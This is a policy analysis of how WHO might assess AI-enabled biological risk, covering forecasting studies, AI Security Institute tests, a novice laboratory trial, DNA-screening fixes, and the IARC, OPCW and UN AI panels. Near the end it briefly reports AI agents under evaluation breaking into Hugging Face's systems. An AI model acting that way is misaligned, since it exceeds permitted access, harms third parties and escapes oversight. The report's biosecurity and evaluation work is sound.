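Even a panel with the right mix of disciplines has to guess where nobody has taken measurements. Researchers have now checked some of those guesses about AI and biology. Experts thought AI would not match top virologists on a written test until after 2030, but it did so within months. Another group then expected AI to help beginners in a laboratory much more than it did.

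### A forecast overtaken within months

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. Most of the experts had a doctorate, and 59% reported expertise in both fields. The institute asked how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how various AI abilities would change that likelihood.

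The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%, or about one such epidemic every 330 years. The estimate rose to 1.5%, or one every 67 years, if AI could match the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a written test of troubleshooting virology experiments. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

Most participants expected AI to reach that standard after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, the non-profit that advises NTI's working group on testing, then found that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it by April 2025. A ministry that relied on the experts' dates would have thought it had five years to prepare when it had none. Putting the questions to a new model corrected the error, which more discussion among the 68 participants probably would not have done.

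The risk estimates are much harder to check. Since o3 had met the condition, the experts' answers implied a risk of about 1.5% for 2028. But when the institute surveyed a different group of 77 people later in 2025, the median was again 0.3%, even though the new question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The second group may not have known about o3, or may have given the test less weight once a model had passed it. The wording of the first question may also have raised the 1.5% estimate, because asking people how much an ability would increase a risk encourages them to give a higher number.

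### How good are forecasts of AI?

The mistake in the virology forecast was part of a wider pattern. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

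Todd's forecasts were bolder than most. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but it reached 40% a year early and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

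Forecasts over a shorter period look better. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast of the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Forecasters were also fairly close on tests of programming and computer use, but 20 percentage points too low on a test of cybersecurity. Todd thinks many people, himself included, went wrong because they doubted that the faster progress since 2024 would last. If he is right, a panel could avoid much of the error by revising its forecasts every few months.

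Replacing the experts with professional forecasters would not obviously help. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers a 2022 exercise with 169 participants, in which superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025.

These results are a good reason to test what AI can do, where that is possible, rather than have a panel guess. They are weaker evidence about the rest of a panel's work. Todd scored mainly areas where AI moved quickly, and he notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output so far. Panels also do more than predict dates. WHO's 2012 bird flu meeting was useful because its participants saw that nobody could run a system for sharing the withheld details, and no test of the kind used on AI would have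 revealed that.

The experts of 2025 may likewise have been better judges of safeguards than of dates. The institute asked them to imagine that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make a flu virus. The median expert put the annual risk in that case at 1.25%, falling to 0.4% if AI companies prevented users from getting round their safeguards and the law required DNA companies to screen customers and orders. The exact figures deserve little trust, but the judgement that the two measures together would remove most of the added risk doesn't depend on when AI reaches a given score.

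### What the AI Security Institute measures

The British government founded the AI Security Institute in 2023 to test advanced AI, and the institute's tests cover models' chemical and biological abilities. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests of more than 30 models.

The simplest tests are two private sets of questions, one in biology and one in chemistry, with over 280 questions each. The questions are open-ended, so a model can't pick the right answer from a list. People with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models first beat the biology experts in early 2024. By 2025 the best models scored up to 60% higher than those experts, which works out to a score of about 61%.

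The institute also asks models to write protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. Two AI graders score each protocol out of ten, and a score below five means it lacks something essential. These scores alone would show only how other AI models rated the text, so the institute had a selection of the protocols carried out in a laboratory to see whether they worked. Models began writing feasible protocols in late 2024.

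A further study tested whether AI helps non-experts write a protocol for recovering a virus from its genetic material. Those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as those with the internet alone (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

This result is easy to misread because odds differ from probability. If, hypothetically, 20% of the internet group succeeded, their odds were 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying those odds by 4.7 gives about 1.18, which is a success rate of 54%, or 2.7 times the original 20%. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* described success as "almost five times more likely", which would be true only if very few of the internet group had succeeded. A panel that relied on the news coverage could easily have overstated the effect.

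The institute also found limits to what models could do. For example, they could find the genetic sequences they needed in online databases but struggled to complete a whole DNA design. A panel might have had a general impression that AI was good at biology, but it could hardly have worked out where in a task the models failed.

Outsiders can't check all of this, because the institute withholds the details of its most dangerous tests to prevent misuse. Its report also mentions its own studies of novices doing physical laboratory work. According to Transformer, the novices succeeded at hard tasks, but without a comparison group's success rate, that finding doesn't show how much the AI contributed. The institute said it aimed to publish more of these results.

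### Novices in a real laboratory

Active Site, an American non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, has now run a chatbot trial like the one imagined at the start. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the eight-week experiment, the largest public trial of its kind.

The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks' experience of the main techniques. They assigned 76 at random to a group that could use the internet but not AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before being assigned to a group.

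Participants then worked alone on five tasks for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Together the tasks simulated building a virus from a known genetic sequence, but the virus they made was a harmless one used in gene therapy. Staff taught them only laboratory safety. The people who assessed the samples did not know which participants had used AI.

The main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance, was how many people would complete all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so.

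The AI group did better on some other measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, and did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but passed it when the researchers counted only people who attended nearly every session. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

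The pooled estimate deserves less weight than the main result because the researchers chose that analysis after seeing how few people finished. Still, the consistent results across the stages suggest that AI helped people start and make progress, even though it didn't help enough of them finish within eight weeks.

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that almost none of the 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists surveyed predicted this result.

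| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters' median | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Actual success rate | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the work best, but their forecasts were the least accurate. Perhaps they had forgotten how hard it was to learn, although with only 17 of them the gap could be partly due to chance. The superforecasters were the most accurate, but this may reflect a habit of expecting little change rather than an understanding of laboratories. They gave the lowest estimates here and were among the most sceptical about AI in Todd's comparison. The same habit would produce bad forecasts when a lot changes.

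The experts of 2025 underestimated AI on a written test and overestimated how much it would help in a laboratory. No simple correction, such as assuming AI will always do better than a panel expects, would have fixed both errors.

### Why test scores and laboratory results disagree

A computer-based study makes it unlikely that the trial's result came from the models being poor at biology. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. They also beat experts without AI on three of the four sets with expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, which participants in the laboratory trial could also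 use.

Zhang and colleagues had only 57 participants, some of whom had tested language models before, but the effect is too large for these limitations alone to explain. Nearly the same models helped a great deal with on-screen problems but much less with hands-on laboratory work.

A test question supplies most of what the model needs to answer it, but a beginner in a laboratory has to notice that something is wrong, describe it, and judge whether the model's reply makes sense. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Steph Batalis (2026) points out that a model's ability to find errors planted in a published protocol is not direct evidence that it can help a person work out why a real experiment failed. Batalis, a biochemist by training, argues that people should read AI safety tests as they would any other experiment, asking what the researchers measured and which claims that supports.

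Beginners also used the models badly. In Zhang's study, the models often scored higher on their own than novices did using them, so people were ignoring or spoiling good answers. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells than those who used them less, so more use alone probably would not have helped.

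Some laboratory skill is also hard to put into words. Biologists call it tacit knowledge, and many have long regarded it as the main obstacle to an amateur who wants to make a weapon. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. A video can show how to hold an instrument or what healthy cells look like.

But the models also gave wrong advice. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers at SecureBio and RAND, published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a second look at the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They examined the DNA-assembly task, part of which is planning that needs no manual skill. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials, of whom 12 succeeded. According to the notebooks, only 29 of the 56 had a workable plan in their last attempt.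 The success rate for the hands-on part was therefore 12 out of 29, or 41%, rather than 12 out of 56, or 21%.

The people who planned correctly may have been generally more able, so the others might not have reached 41% even with good advice. But the result weakens the argument that manual skill was the main barrier. It also matters for the future, because Rodriguez and colleagues found that AI models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants.

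### What a null result can rule out

As with the trial imagined at the start, finding no significant difference doesn't prove that AI had no effect. The main result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter of what it would be without AI, or multiplying it by 2.6.

The researchers had planned for 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, a difference that 153 people would have been enough to detect. Only nine people finished, so the trial lost most of its statistical power. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard formula, a trial would need more than 300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

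The trial is much more informative about large effects. With 4 successes among 77 people, the 95% confidence interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about 2% to 13%. This excludes the virologists' forecast of 40%, the overall forecast of 27% and the superforecasters' 16%. At least under these conditions, chatbots in mid-2025 could not turn most beginners into competent virologists in two months.

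The researchers made the work easier by supplying the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and by separating the work into distinct tasks. But participants could work only during the sessions, could not ask another person for help, and had eight weeks. A determined group with a year might do better. The trial also tested only beginners, so it does not show whether AI helps a trained biologist, who needs less help to become dangerous.

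A panel should also consider the internet group, in which five people with almost no experience finished all three tasks without any AI. Discussions of uplift tend to focus on the difference between the groups, but a health ministry should also care about what people can do without AI, which AI safeguards can't reduce.

### Repairing DNA screening before publication

Publishing the novice trial's results carried fairly little danger. But sometimes the finding itself is hazardous, and then researchers need other institutions before they can safely publish anything.

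Companies that make DNA to order use software to look for dangerous requests. In October 2025, Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and colleagues from the screening and DNA industries published *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* in *Science*. They had found that AI protein design exposed a weakness in this software, and had worked with the software's makers to fix most of the weakness before publication.

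The researchers found the problem by experiment, then told the affected companies and government officials in confidence, much as security researchers warn a software company before announcing a flaw. They published only after the companies had improved their products.

The researchers also had to decide what to do with the data. IBBIS, the biosecurity organisation that NTI created, agreed to vet requests for access, which nobody had agreed to do for the details missing from the bird flu papers. IBBIS holds the sensitive data and methods, sorted by how hazardous they are, and checks who applicants are and why they want access. *Science* accepted this arrangement as a condition of publishing an incomplete account.

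An expert group could have suspected that AI-designed proteins would escape screening, and NTI's working group on design tools had already discussed that possibility in September 2024. But the companies needed the experiment to learn how serious the problem was and whether a repair had worked. Contacts between competing companies made the repair possible, and it helped that a small number of companies and software makers controlled the screening, as the two smallpox laboratories control the virus.

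Withholding details may not work for long if an AI system can reconstruct them. The AI Security Institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) introduces a test, built with SecureBio, of whether AI agents can recreate a biological design tool from limited public information. INHR's endorsers and WHO's journal publishers would need answers to this sort of question before relying on restricted access.

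### How long research takes, and what it costs

Direct research has a reputation for being slow, but so are many advisory groups.

| Work | Start | Public result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active Site's novice trial | First session, June 2025 | February 2026 | Just under 8 months |
| AI Security Institute's overview of its tests | Testing began November 2023 | December 2025 | About 25 months |
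| WHO dual-use group | Meeting of April 2024 | September 2024 | Just over 5 months |
| WHO genome editing committee | December 2018 | July 2021 | About 31 months |
| WHO origins group | Late 2021 | June 2025 | About 3½ years |

The comparison is rough because the trial's eight months leave out planning and fundraising, while the dual-use group's five months cover only the wait for a meeting report. An advisory group can also answer quickly when it has to, as the genome editing committee did when it issued its most urgent advice after three months. Researchers can't shorten an eight-week experiment by writing the report faster.

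The AI Security Institute's long wait to publish affected mainly the public. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes the December report as the institute's first public overview after two years of tests. Until then, the institute had shared its results mostly with AI companies and within government. A company could therefore fix a problem long before outsiders heard of it, but a health ministry in Uganda or Indonesia had no way to use the findings.

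Panels are clearly cheaper. Participants in the novice trial attended 37 sessions on average, or about 22,600 hours of paid work in total. At an assumed $20 an hour, their pay would be around $450,000, before the laboratory, materials and staff. A 90-minute meeting of WHO's 20-member dual-use group takes 30 hours of unpaid time, and a three-day meeting perhaps 500. The secretariat's work and flights to Geneva add to the panel's cost, but probably not enough to match the trial's.

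Once someone has written a test like the Virology Capabilities Test, giving it to another model takes little extra work, while a laboratory trial has to start again with new beginners each time. So it makes sense to run written tests on every important model and save laboratory trials for when the scores, or a new kind of tool, suggest that the last trial's results no longer apply.

New models often arrive before research on older ones is finished. OpenAI released GPT-5 while the novice trial was still running, and had released GPT-5.5 by April 2026, two months after Hong and colleagues published, so their results already described older models. The second analysis of the transcripts took until November 2026, more than 14 months after the last session. A forum can discuss how an old result might apply to a new model, but it will again be guessing.

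### Access, funding and the question of acceptable risk

Researchers who test AI also depend on the companies that make it. Anyone can pay to use a public model, but the novice trial used versions without safety filters, and outside researchers can't normally remove the filters from a model that runs on a company's servers. A company that disliked a project could refuse access. Companies can also refuse to give panels information, but a panel can still publish advice without their cooperation.

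The trial's funding raises a similar concern. Its funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading AI companies set up, and Sentinel Bio, one of the organisations that endorsed INHR's recommendations. Each had a representative on the advisory board that reviewed the risks of publishing the trial and authorised its release. Hong and colleagues state that the funders had no authority over the design. They also registered their plans in advance and kept the analysts from knowing who had used AI. These are stronger protections than a declaration of interests because they make it hard to bias the results deliberately. But they would not have stopped a board from blocking publication, so a board of this kind would be more convincing without funders on it.

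The trial also relied on a small expert forum, its advisory board. The members came from biosecurity, virology and national security, and they had to judge whether the benefits of publication outweighed the dangers, a question that no measurement could have settled.

A trial also cannot show how much a given success rate changes the risk of an outbreak. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 5% of those without. The forecasters' median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, whether accidental or deliberate, rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. That increase was their judgement of what a fivefold difference measured in the laboratory would mean for the risk.

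Forecasters disagreed widely about that judgement. Before they saw the trial's results, the middle half of their estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the range became much narrower. Evidence from the trial may have brought their estimates closer together, but they had also seen one another's forecasts, and people often move towards the group whether or not it is right.

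Asking in advance how each possible result would change people's minds is still a good idea, and WHO could adopt it. If an advisory group stated before the next trial what success rate would lead it to recommend new safeguards, its members could not later dismiss an inconvenient result as unimportant.

Governments would still have to choose what rate of risk to accept. If the annual risk rises from 0.3% to 1.5%, the expected toll rises from at least 300 deaths a year to at least 1,500. Some governments would restrict useful AI models to prevent that, and others would think the medical benefits were worth more. The people at risk also live in many countries that have no AI developer to regulate, so a laboratory in Massachusetts can't make the choice for them, however well it runs its trial.

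## How do institutions combine panels with research of their own?

An institution that runs experiments and also convenes outside experts has to prevent the people who produce the evidence from making the final judgment on it. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), WHO's cancer agency, has dealt with this problem for more than fifty years. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning those weapons, has both a scientific advisory board and a laboratory. In AI, two international bodies review evidence but produce none.

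| Body | Who produces the evidence | Who judges it | Who decides what to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| IARC | Scientists everywhere, including its own | A working group of outside experts | National governments and health agencies |
| OPCW | Its laboratory, designated laboratories in member states, outside researchers | The advisory board and its temporary groups | The Director-General and member states |
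| International AI Safety Report and UN panel on AI | AI companies, government institutes, universities | Outside experts | Governments and companies |

### How IARC classifies a cause of cancer

Staff at the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) work with cancer registries to track how cancer rates differ between countries and over time, and they study early detection and prevention (World Cancer Congress, *International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC)*). IARC also convenes working groups of outside experts to judge whether particular chemicals, jobs, infections and other exposures can cause cancer, under rules set out in IARC (2019).

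IARC has convened a separate advisory group about every five years since 1984 to recommend which agents to review. IARC asks scientists and government agencies for nominations, and since 2003 it has also asked the public. The group considers how many people might be exposed to an agent and how likely the agent is to be a hazard. IARC then chooses from the group's list for each new volume, though it can add something urgent. WHO's horizon scans were not linked to later work in this way.

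About a year before a working group meets, IARC announces the subjects and calls for data and experts. The classification then has five steps:

1. **Find the studies.** IARC's staff search the medical databases, and the working group adds anything they missed.
2. **Select them.** Staff discard irrelevant papers by title and summary. The experts check that work, read the remaining papers in full and record why they exclude any.
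3. **Judge their quality.** The experts look at how each study was designed, carried out and reported, and may give some studies more weight.
4. **Describe them.** They summarise each study's methods and results, with its strengths and weaknesses.
5. **Weigh the evidence.** Subgroups grade the evidence from humans, from animals and on biological mechanisms. The whole group then combines the grades into one classification.

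The group meets at IARC for about eight days to finish this. IARC publishes a summary within two to four weeks and aims to publish the full volume within about nine months.

Most members of IARC's panels have published research on the subject, so they often have to assess evidence that includes their own papers. IARC requires people with no connection to a study to write or review its summary and to lead the discussion of it. The study's author can still stay in the room and take part in the final classification, so the rule reduces bias without removing it. IARC doesn't exclude everyone who has worked on the subject because it considers their specialist knowledge more important than removing the remaining bias.

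IARC is stricter about conflicts of interest. An expert with a serious conflict can attend only as an "invited specialist", who may join the discussion but may not write about the cancer evidence or take part in the classification. IARC's staff scientists can't take part in the classification either, except to explain the rules. This separates producing evidence from judging it, because their colleagues may have run one of the studies under review.

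IARC also publishes the participants' names and a summary of their interests two months before the meeting, so that outsiders can report anything missing. WHO kept its flu advisers' names private in 2009 to protect them from pressure, whereas IARC forbids observers and third parties to lobby participants and asks participants to report anyone who tries.

The rules give dissent less protection. Consensus means broad agreement, and the chair may poll the group if agreement isn't apparent. IARC doesn't release the drafts, because it thinks they would mislead people about the position the group reached after a week of discussion. That may be true, but without the drafts, readers are less able to tell whether a decision was close.

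Working groups don't recommend regulations, or even further research. Governments and other agencies decide what to do.

### Two answers about aspartame

On 14 July 2023, two expert bodies published findings on aspartame, the sweetener in many diet drinks. IARC's working group classified it as "possibly carcinogenic to humans". The Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA) kept its daily limit of 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. IARC and JECFA's *Aspartame hazard and risk assessment results released* (2023) reports both results.

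The limit for a 70-kilogram adult is 2,800 milligrams a day. If a can of diet drink contains 200 to 300 milligrams of aspartame, that person would have to drink more than 9 to 14 cans a day to exceed the limit, assuming they got none from other food.

Aspartame could be called both a possible cause of cancer and safe at nine cans a day because IARC and JECFA had asked different questions. IARC assessed the strength of the evidence that aspartame could cause cancer, while JECFA assessed the risk to the public from its use in food, according to FSAI's *Aspartame* (2023), a notice from Ireland's food safety regulator. In the usual terms, IARC looks for a *hazard*, something capable of causing harm, and JECFA estimates a *risk*, the probability of harm at a given exposure.

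IARC's Group 2B is the third of four levels, which rank how strong the evidence is, not how dangerous the substance is. The working group had found limited evidence of a link to one type of liver cancer in people, and limited evidence from animal studies and on how the substance might cause cancer. JECFA also considered the human and animal evidence and found the link to cancer unconvincing. So the two bodies interpreted the studies fairly similarly, and most of the apparent conflict arose because they were answering different questions.

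IARC has a reason to report hazards even when the risk looks low, since exposure may be widespread and in many populations nobody has measured it. But a shopper learns very little from a finding of hazard alone, so releasing the two results together was sensible. IARC says that for each evaluation it invites WHO headquarters to appoint a contact who joins the meeting's secretariat, a procedure that helps with coordination.

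The same confusion could easily arise over chatbots and biology. The hazard question is whether a chatbot can help a novice with work that could produce a dangerous virus, and the risk question is how much that chatbot, with its safeguards on, raises the chance of an outbreak. A panel that read the studies of 2026 could reasonably answer "yes, with some tasks" to the first and "perhaps very little, but nobody knows" to the second. If two WHO groups gave those answers in different months, the press would probably report a disagreement. WHO could avoid this by writing down which question a group must answer, and for which models and users, before choosing its members.

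IARC's working groups generally consider only public studies, so that anyone can check the evidence. That rule would work badly in AIxBio, where some of the most informative results, including those from the AI Security Institute's most dangerous tests, are secret for good reason. A panel would have to either ignore those results or ask readers to trust evidence they can't see.

### The chemical weapons body and its laboratories

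The OPCW's inspectors sometimes have to establish whether a sample contains a banned chemical when a government may deny the allegation. The OPCW Laboratory therefore organises regular tests in which laboratories in member states have to identify the chemicals in samples of undisclosed content. Only laboratories that do well can become or remain "designated laboratories". When the OPCW needs a sample analysed, it sends portions to at least two of them, so no government has to trust a single laboratory or the OPCW's own.

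The Scientific Advisory Board follows developments in science and sends recommendations to the Director-General. The laboratory keeps the board informed. At one session, the board heard from the laboratory and ten outside speakers (OPCW, 2025).

The board's biggest recent project on AI was a temporary working group that ran throughout 2025. Its 15 members came from 14 countries and were drawn from the board, universities and the technology and chemical industries. According to the group's final report, OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the European Union and the United States helped pay for the work and China hosted one of the three main meetings. Another took place at the OPCW's Centre for Chemistry and Technology, which houses the laboratory (OPCW, 2025). The report came out in March 2026, about 15 months after the group started, or half the time WHO's genome editing committee took.

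The group found that AI tools for planning how to make a chemical speed up legitimate research but could also reduce the time and expertise needed to make a toxic one. It was also concerned that automated laboratories could let people run projects remotely and with fewer skilled chemists, so inspectors may no longer see the signs they have learned to look for.

Several of its 16 recommendations are more concrete than anything WHO has issued on AI and biology. The group wants the OPCW's staff to:

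- keep a list of companies that offer AI tools for planning chemical synthesis, with special attention to tools that anyone can use without a check on who they are
- work out warning signs of misuse, such as unusual patterns of questions on those platforms
- hire data scientists and software engineers
- explore using AI to search for new routes to chemical weapons, particularly ones that rely on uncontrolled ingredients

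WHO could copy the list of companies almost unchanged for biological design tools. The search for new routes is in-house research, and it is risky because a list of easier ways to make a nerve agent would be useful to people who want to make one. The OPCW would have to guard the results closely.

The laboratory's contribution to the board's advice on AI has been modest so far. The working group operated mostly as an ordinary panel. It read material and heard 26 presentations, 13 from invited experts, ten from its members and three from OPCW staff. The laboratories become more important in the next stage. The group recommended that the OPCW evaluate AI models that identify chemicals from instrument readings, and suggested workshops with the designated laboratories to find promising models. It also wanted independent verification of claims about the models' performance. If a company claimed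 that its software recognised 95% of nerve agents, a board could only ask for the evidence, while a laboratory with the right samples could test the software and count its mistakes.

The working group's assessment was purely scientific and technical, and political considerations "rest with the Director-General and States Parties", according to Hotchkiss and Mousannif (2026) in *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*. Peter Hotchkiss is the board's secretary, and Hajar Mousannif was the group's vice-chair.

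This arrangement depends on a treaty under which states declare their chemicals and accept inspections. WHO has nothing comparable for biology, and the Biological Weapons Convention does not even have an advisory board. Chemistry is also easier for a reference laboratory to work on, because the chemistry of a substance such as sarin does not change, whereas an AI company may replace a model while laboratories are still testing it.

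### Panels that depend on other people's tests

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, after the first global AI safety summit, held in Britain in 2023. The second full edition came out in February 2026 (Clare, Prunkl, Andriushchenko et al., 2026). More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of the panel that advised its writers. The listed nominators include China, India, Kenya and the European Union, but not the United States.

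On biology, the writers covered the use of AI to generate a heavily modified virus, apparently the phage work of 2025. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary by a British think tank, concludes that safeguards on the leading companies' models won't apply to open-source biological tools that people have already downloaded. BISI also thinks the governance of biological AI may become a separate subject with its own rules. That would suit WHO, whose expertise is in biology.

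The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is newer and more formal. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members the following February. Their term runs until 11 February 2029, according to Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reported that the vote was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel therefore has broad support, but not from the United States, where most of the leading developers are. Two of its members are American, though all members serve in a personal capacity.

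The UN's AI panel must publish an annual report synthesising existing research and can add shorter briefs on particular subjects. It is not a regulator and won't prescribe policy, according to UNRIC's *UN AI panel begins work on global impact study*. It also cannot deal with military uses of AI.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report in July 2026, after about three months of work that included a three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings. The panel listed the misuse of biology and chemistry by private groups among the subjects on which it could not yet draw confident conclusions. Its members wrote that studies show AI "progressively lowering the expertise threshold" for making bioengineered agents, but that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood.

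The panel's admission of ignorance is fair, but its statement about expertise needs more qualification, and the members cited no study for it at that point. Novices with AI did far better than novices without it at biology problems on a screen, but in Active Site's laboratory trial they were no more likely to finish the core tasks. The panel may have had good reasons for its wording, but a health ministry can't tell from the passage which findings support it.

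The limit on military subjects matters more for biology than for most of the panel's work. The members took it to exclude biological and chemical misuse wherever that concerns the military, so they can consider how a terrorist might use a chatbot but not how a government weapons programme might.

Neither the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI nor WHO's origins group can order a test. According to the AI panel, the consequence is that companies largely design the safety tests of their own models and, apart from some legally required disclosures, government experts mainly see the data that developers choose to share. A panel can point out that information is missing, as WHO's group did with the Wuhan records, but it can't produce that information itself.

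The two bodies are also less independent of each other than they look. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, and the panel cites the Safety Report repeatedly. If both reach the same conclusion about biology, their agreement counts for somewhat less than two separate opinions would.

The UN panel has also had trouble over its funding. It lists the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund as donors. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, Ahmed (2026) reported in September that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assesses. These ties don't show that anyone influenced the findings, but critics could have raised the matter earlier if the panel had published interests before meeting, as IARC does.

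In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, says that governments want assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence. He says an institution that fails to balance these demands loses its authority.

The UN panel has at least shown that a synthesis can be quick. In September 2026 it published its first brief, on an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) concludes that stopping the incident was no assurance that people could reliably control such agents. A similar brief on the novice trial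 would have been useful to health ministries, and WHO could ask for one when the next large study appears.

### What could WHO copy?

Most existing proposals are for new forums. NTI has called for an official international forum on AIxBio risks. The UN panel suggested a permanent UN platform where AI developers, governments and scientists could meet, because the present summits and networks are partial and ad hoc. Nobody appears to have published a costed plan for WHO to produce its own evidence on AIxBio, so the comparison below is inference and its figures are rough estimates.

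A testing unit inside WHO would resemble the AI Security Institute on a much smaller scale. Ten specialists at an assumed $200,000 each would cost $2 million a year, or about 0.1% of WHO's budget for 2026–27, excluding laboratory work. The unit would answer to member states rather than to a company or a single government, which would help its legitimacy.

There are serious objections to a WHO unit, however. After its staff cuts, WHO would struggle to compete with AI companies for specialists, and developers could refuse the unit access to their models. The unit would also hold dangerous findings that all of WHO's member states might feel entitled to read. Much of its work would repeat what the British institute already does.

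With **commissioned studies**, WHO would choose the question and others would do the laboratory work. A novice trial like Active Site's, but large enough for a good chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate, would cost about $1.8 million in participants' pay alone, assuming $20 an hour.

WHO could get more for its money by commissioning tests that nobody else has much reason to run. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, AI models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English. A study of whether a model's biological safeguards work in Swahili or Bengali would need no laboratory, and the results would matter to governments that researchers have mostly overlooked.

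**A network of collaborating centres** would be the cheapest option for WHO, because the centres pay their own staff. On the same assumptions, two or three coordinators might cost $400,000 to $600,000 a year. WHO already has the legal arrangement, and its definition of a centre would not obviously exclude the AI Security Institute. But a centre that pays for its own work can decline a task, and some centres may take money from AI companies.

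Different centres might also get different results from the same model. WHO could check for this much as the OPCW tests its designated laboratories, by sending every centre the same instructions and tasks, none involving dangerous material, and comparing the scores. A centre whose results were far from the others' would have to find out why before WHO relied on it. A ministry in Kampala would then have some reason to believe a result from London if a centre in Nairobi had obtained it too.

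A small network with some money for commissioned studies looks like the best choice for now. It fits WHO's budget and the way WHO usually works, and WHO could start with four or five centres. A testing unit would make more sense if developers were legally required to admit international testers.

WHO would still need a separate group to judge the results, whoever ran the tests, and IARC's rules would suit that group well. Scientists from the centres could explain their studies, with someone else writing the summaries. Staff of AI companies could attend as invited specialists. The dual-use group could judge the results, with some AI evaluators added. Governments and companies would still make the decisions, because WHO has no inspectors like the OPCW's and no treaty that obliges anyone to let them in.
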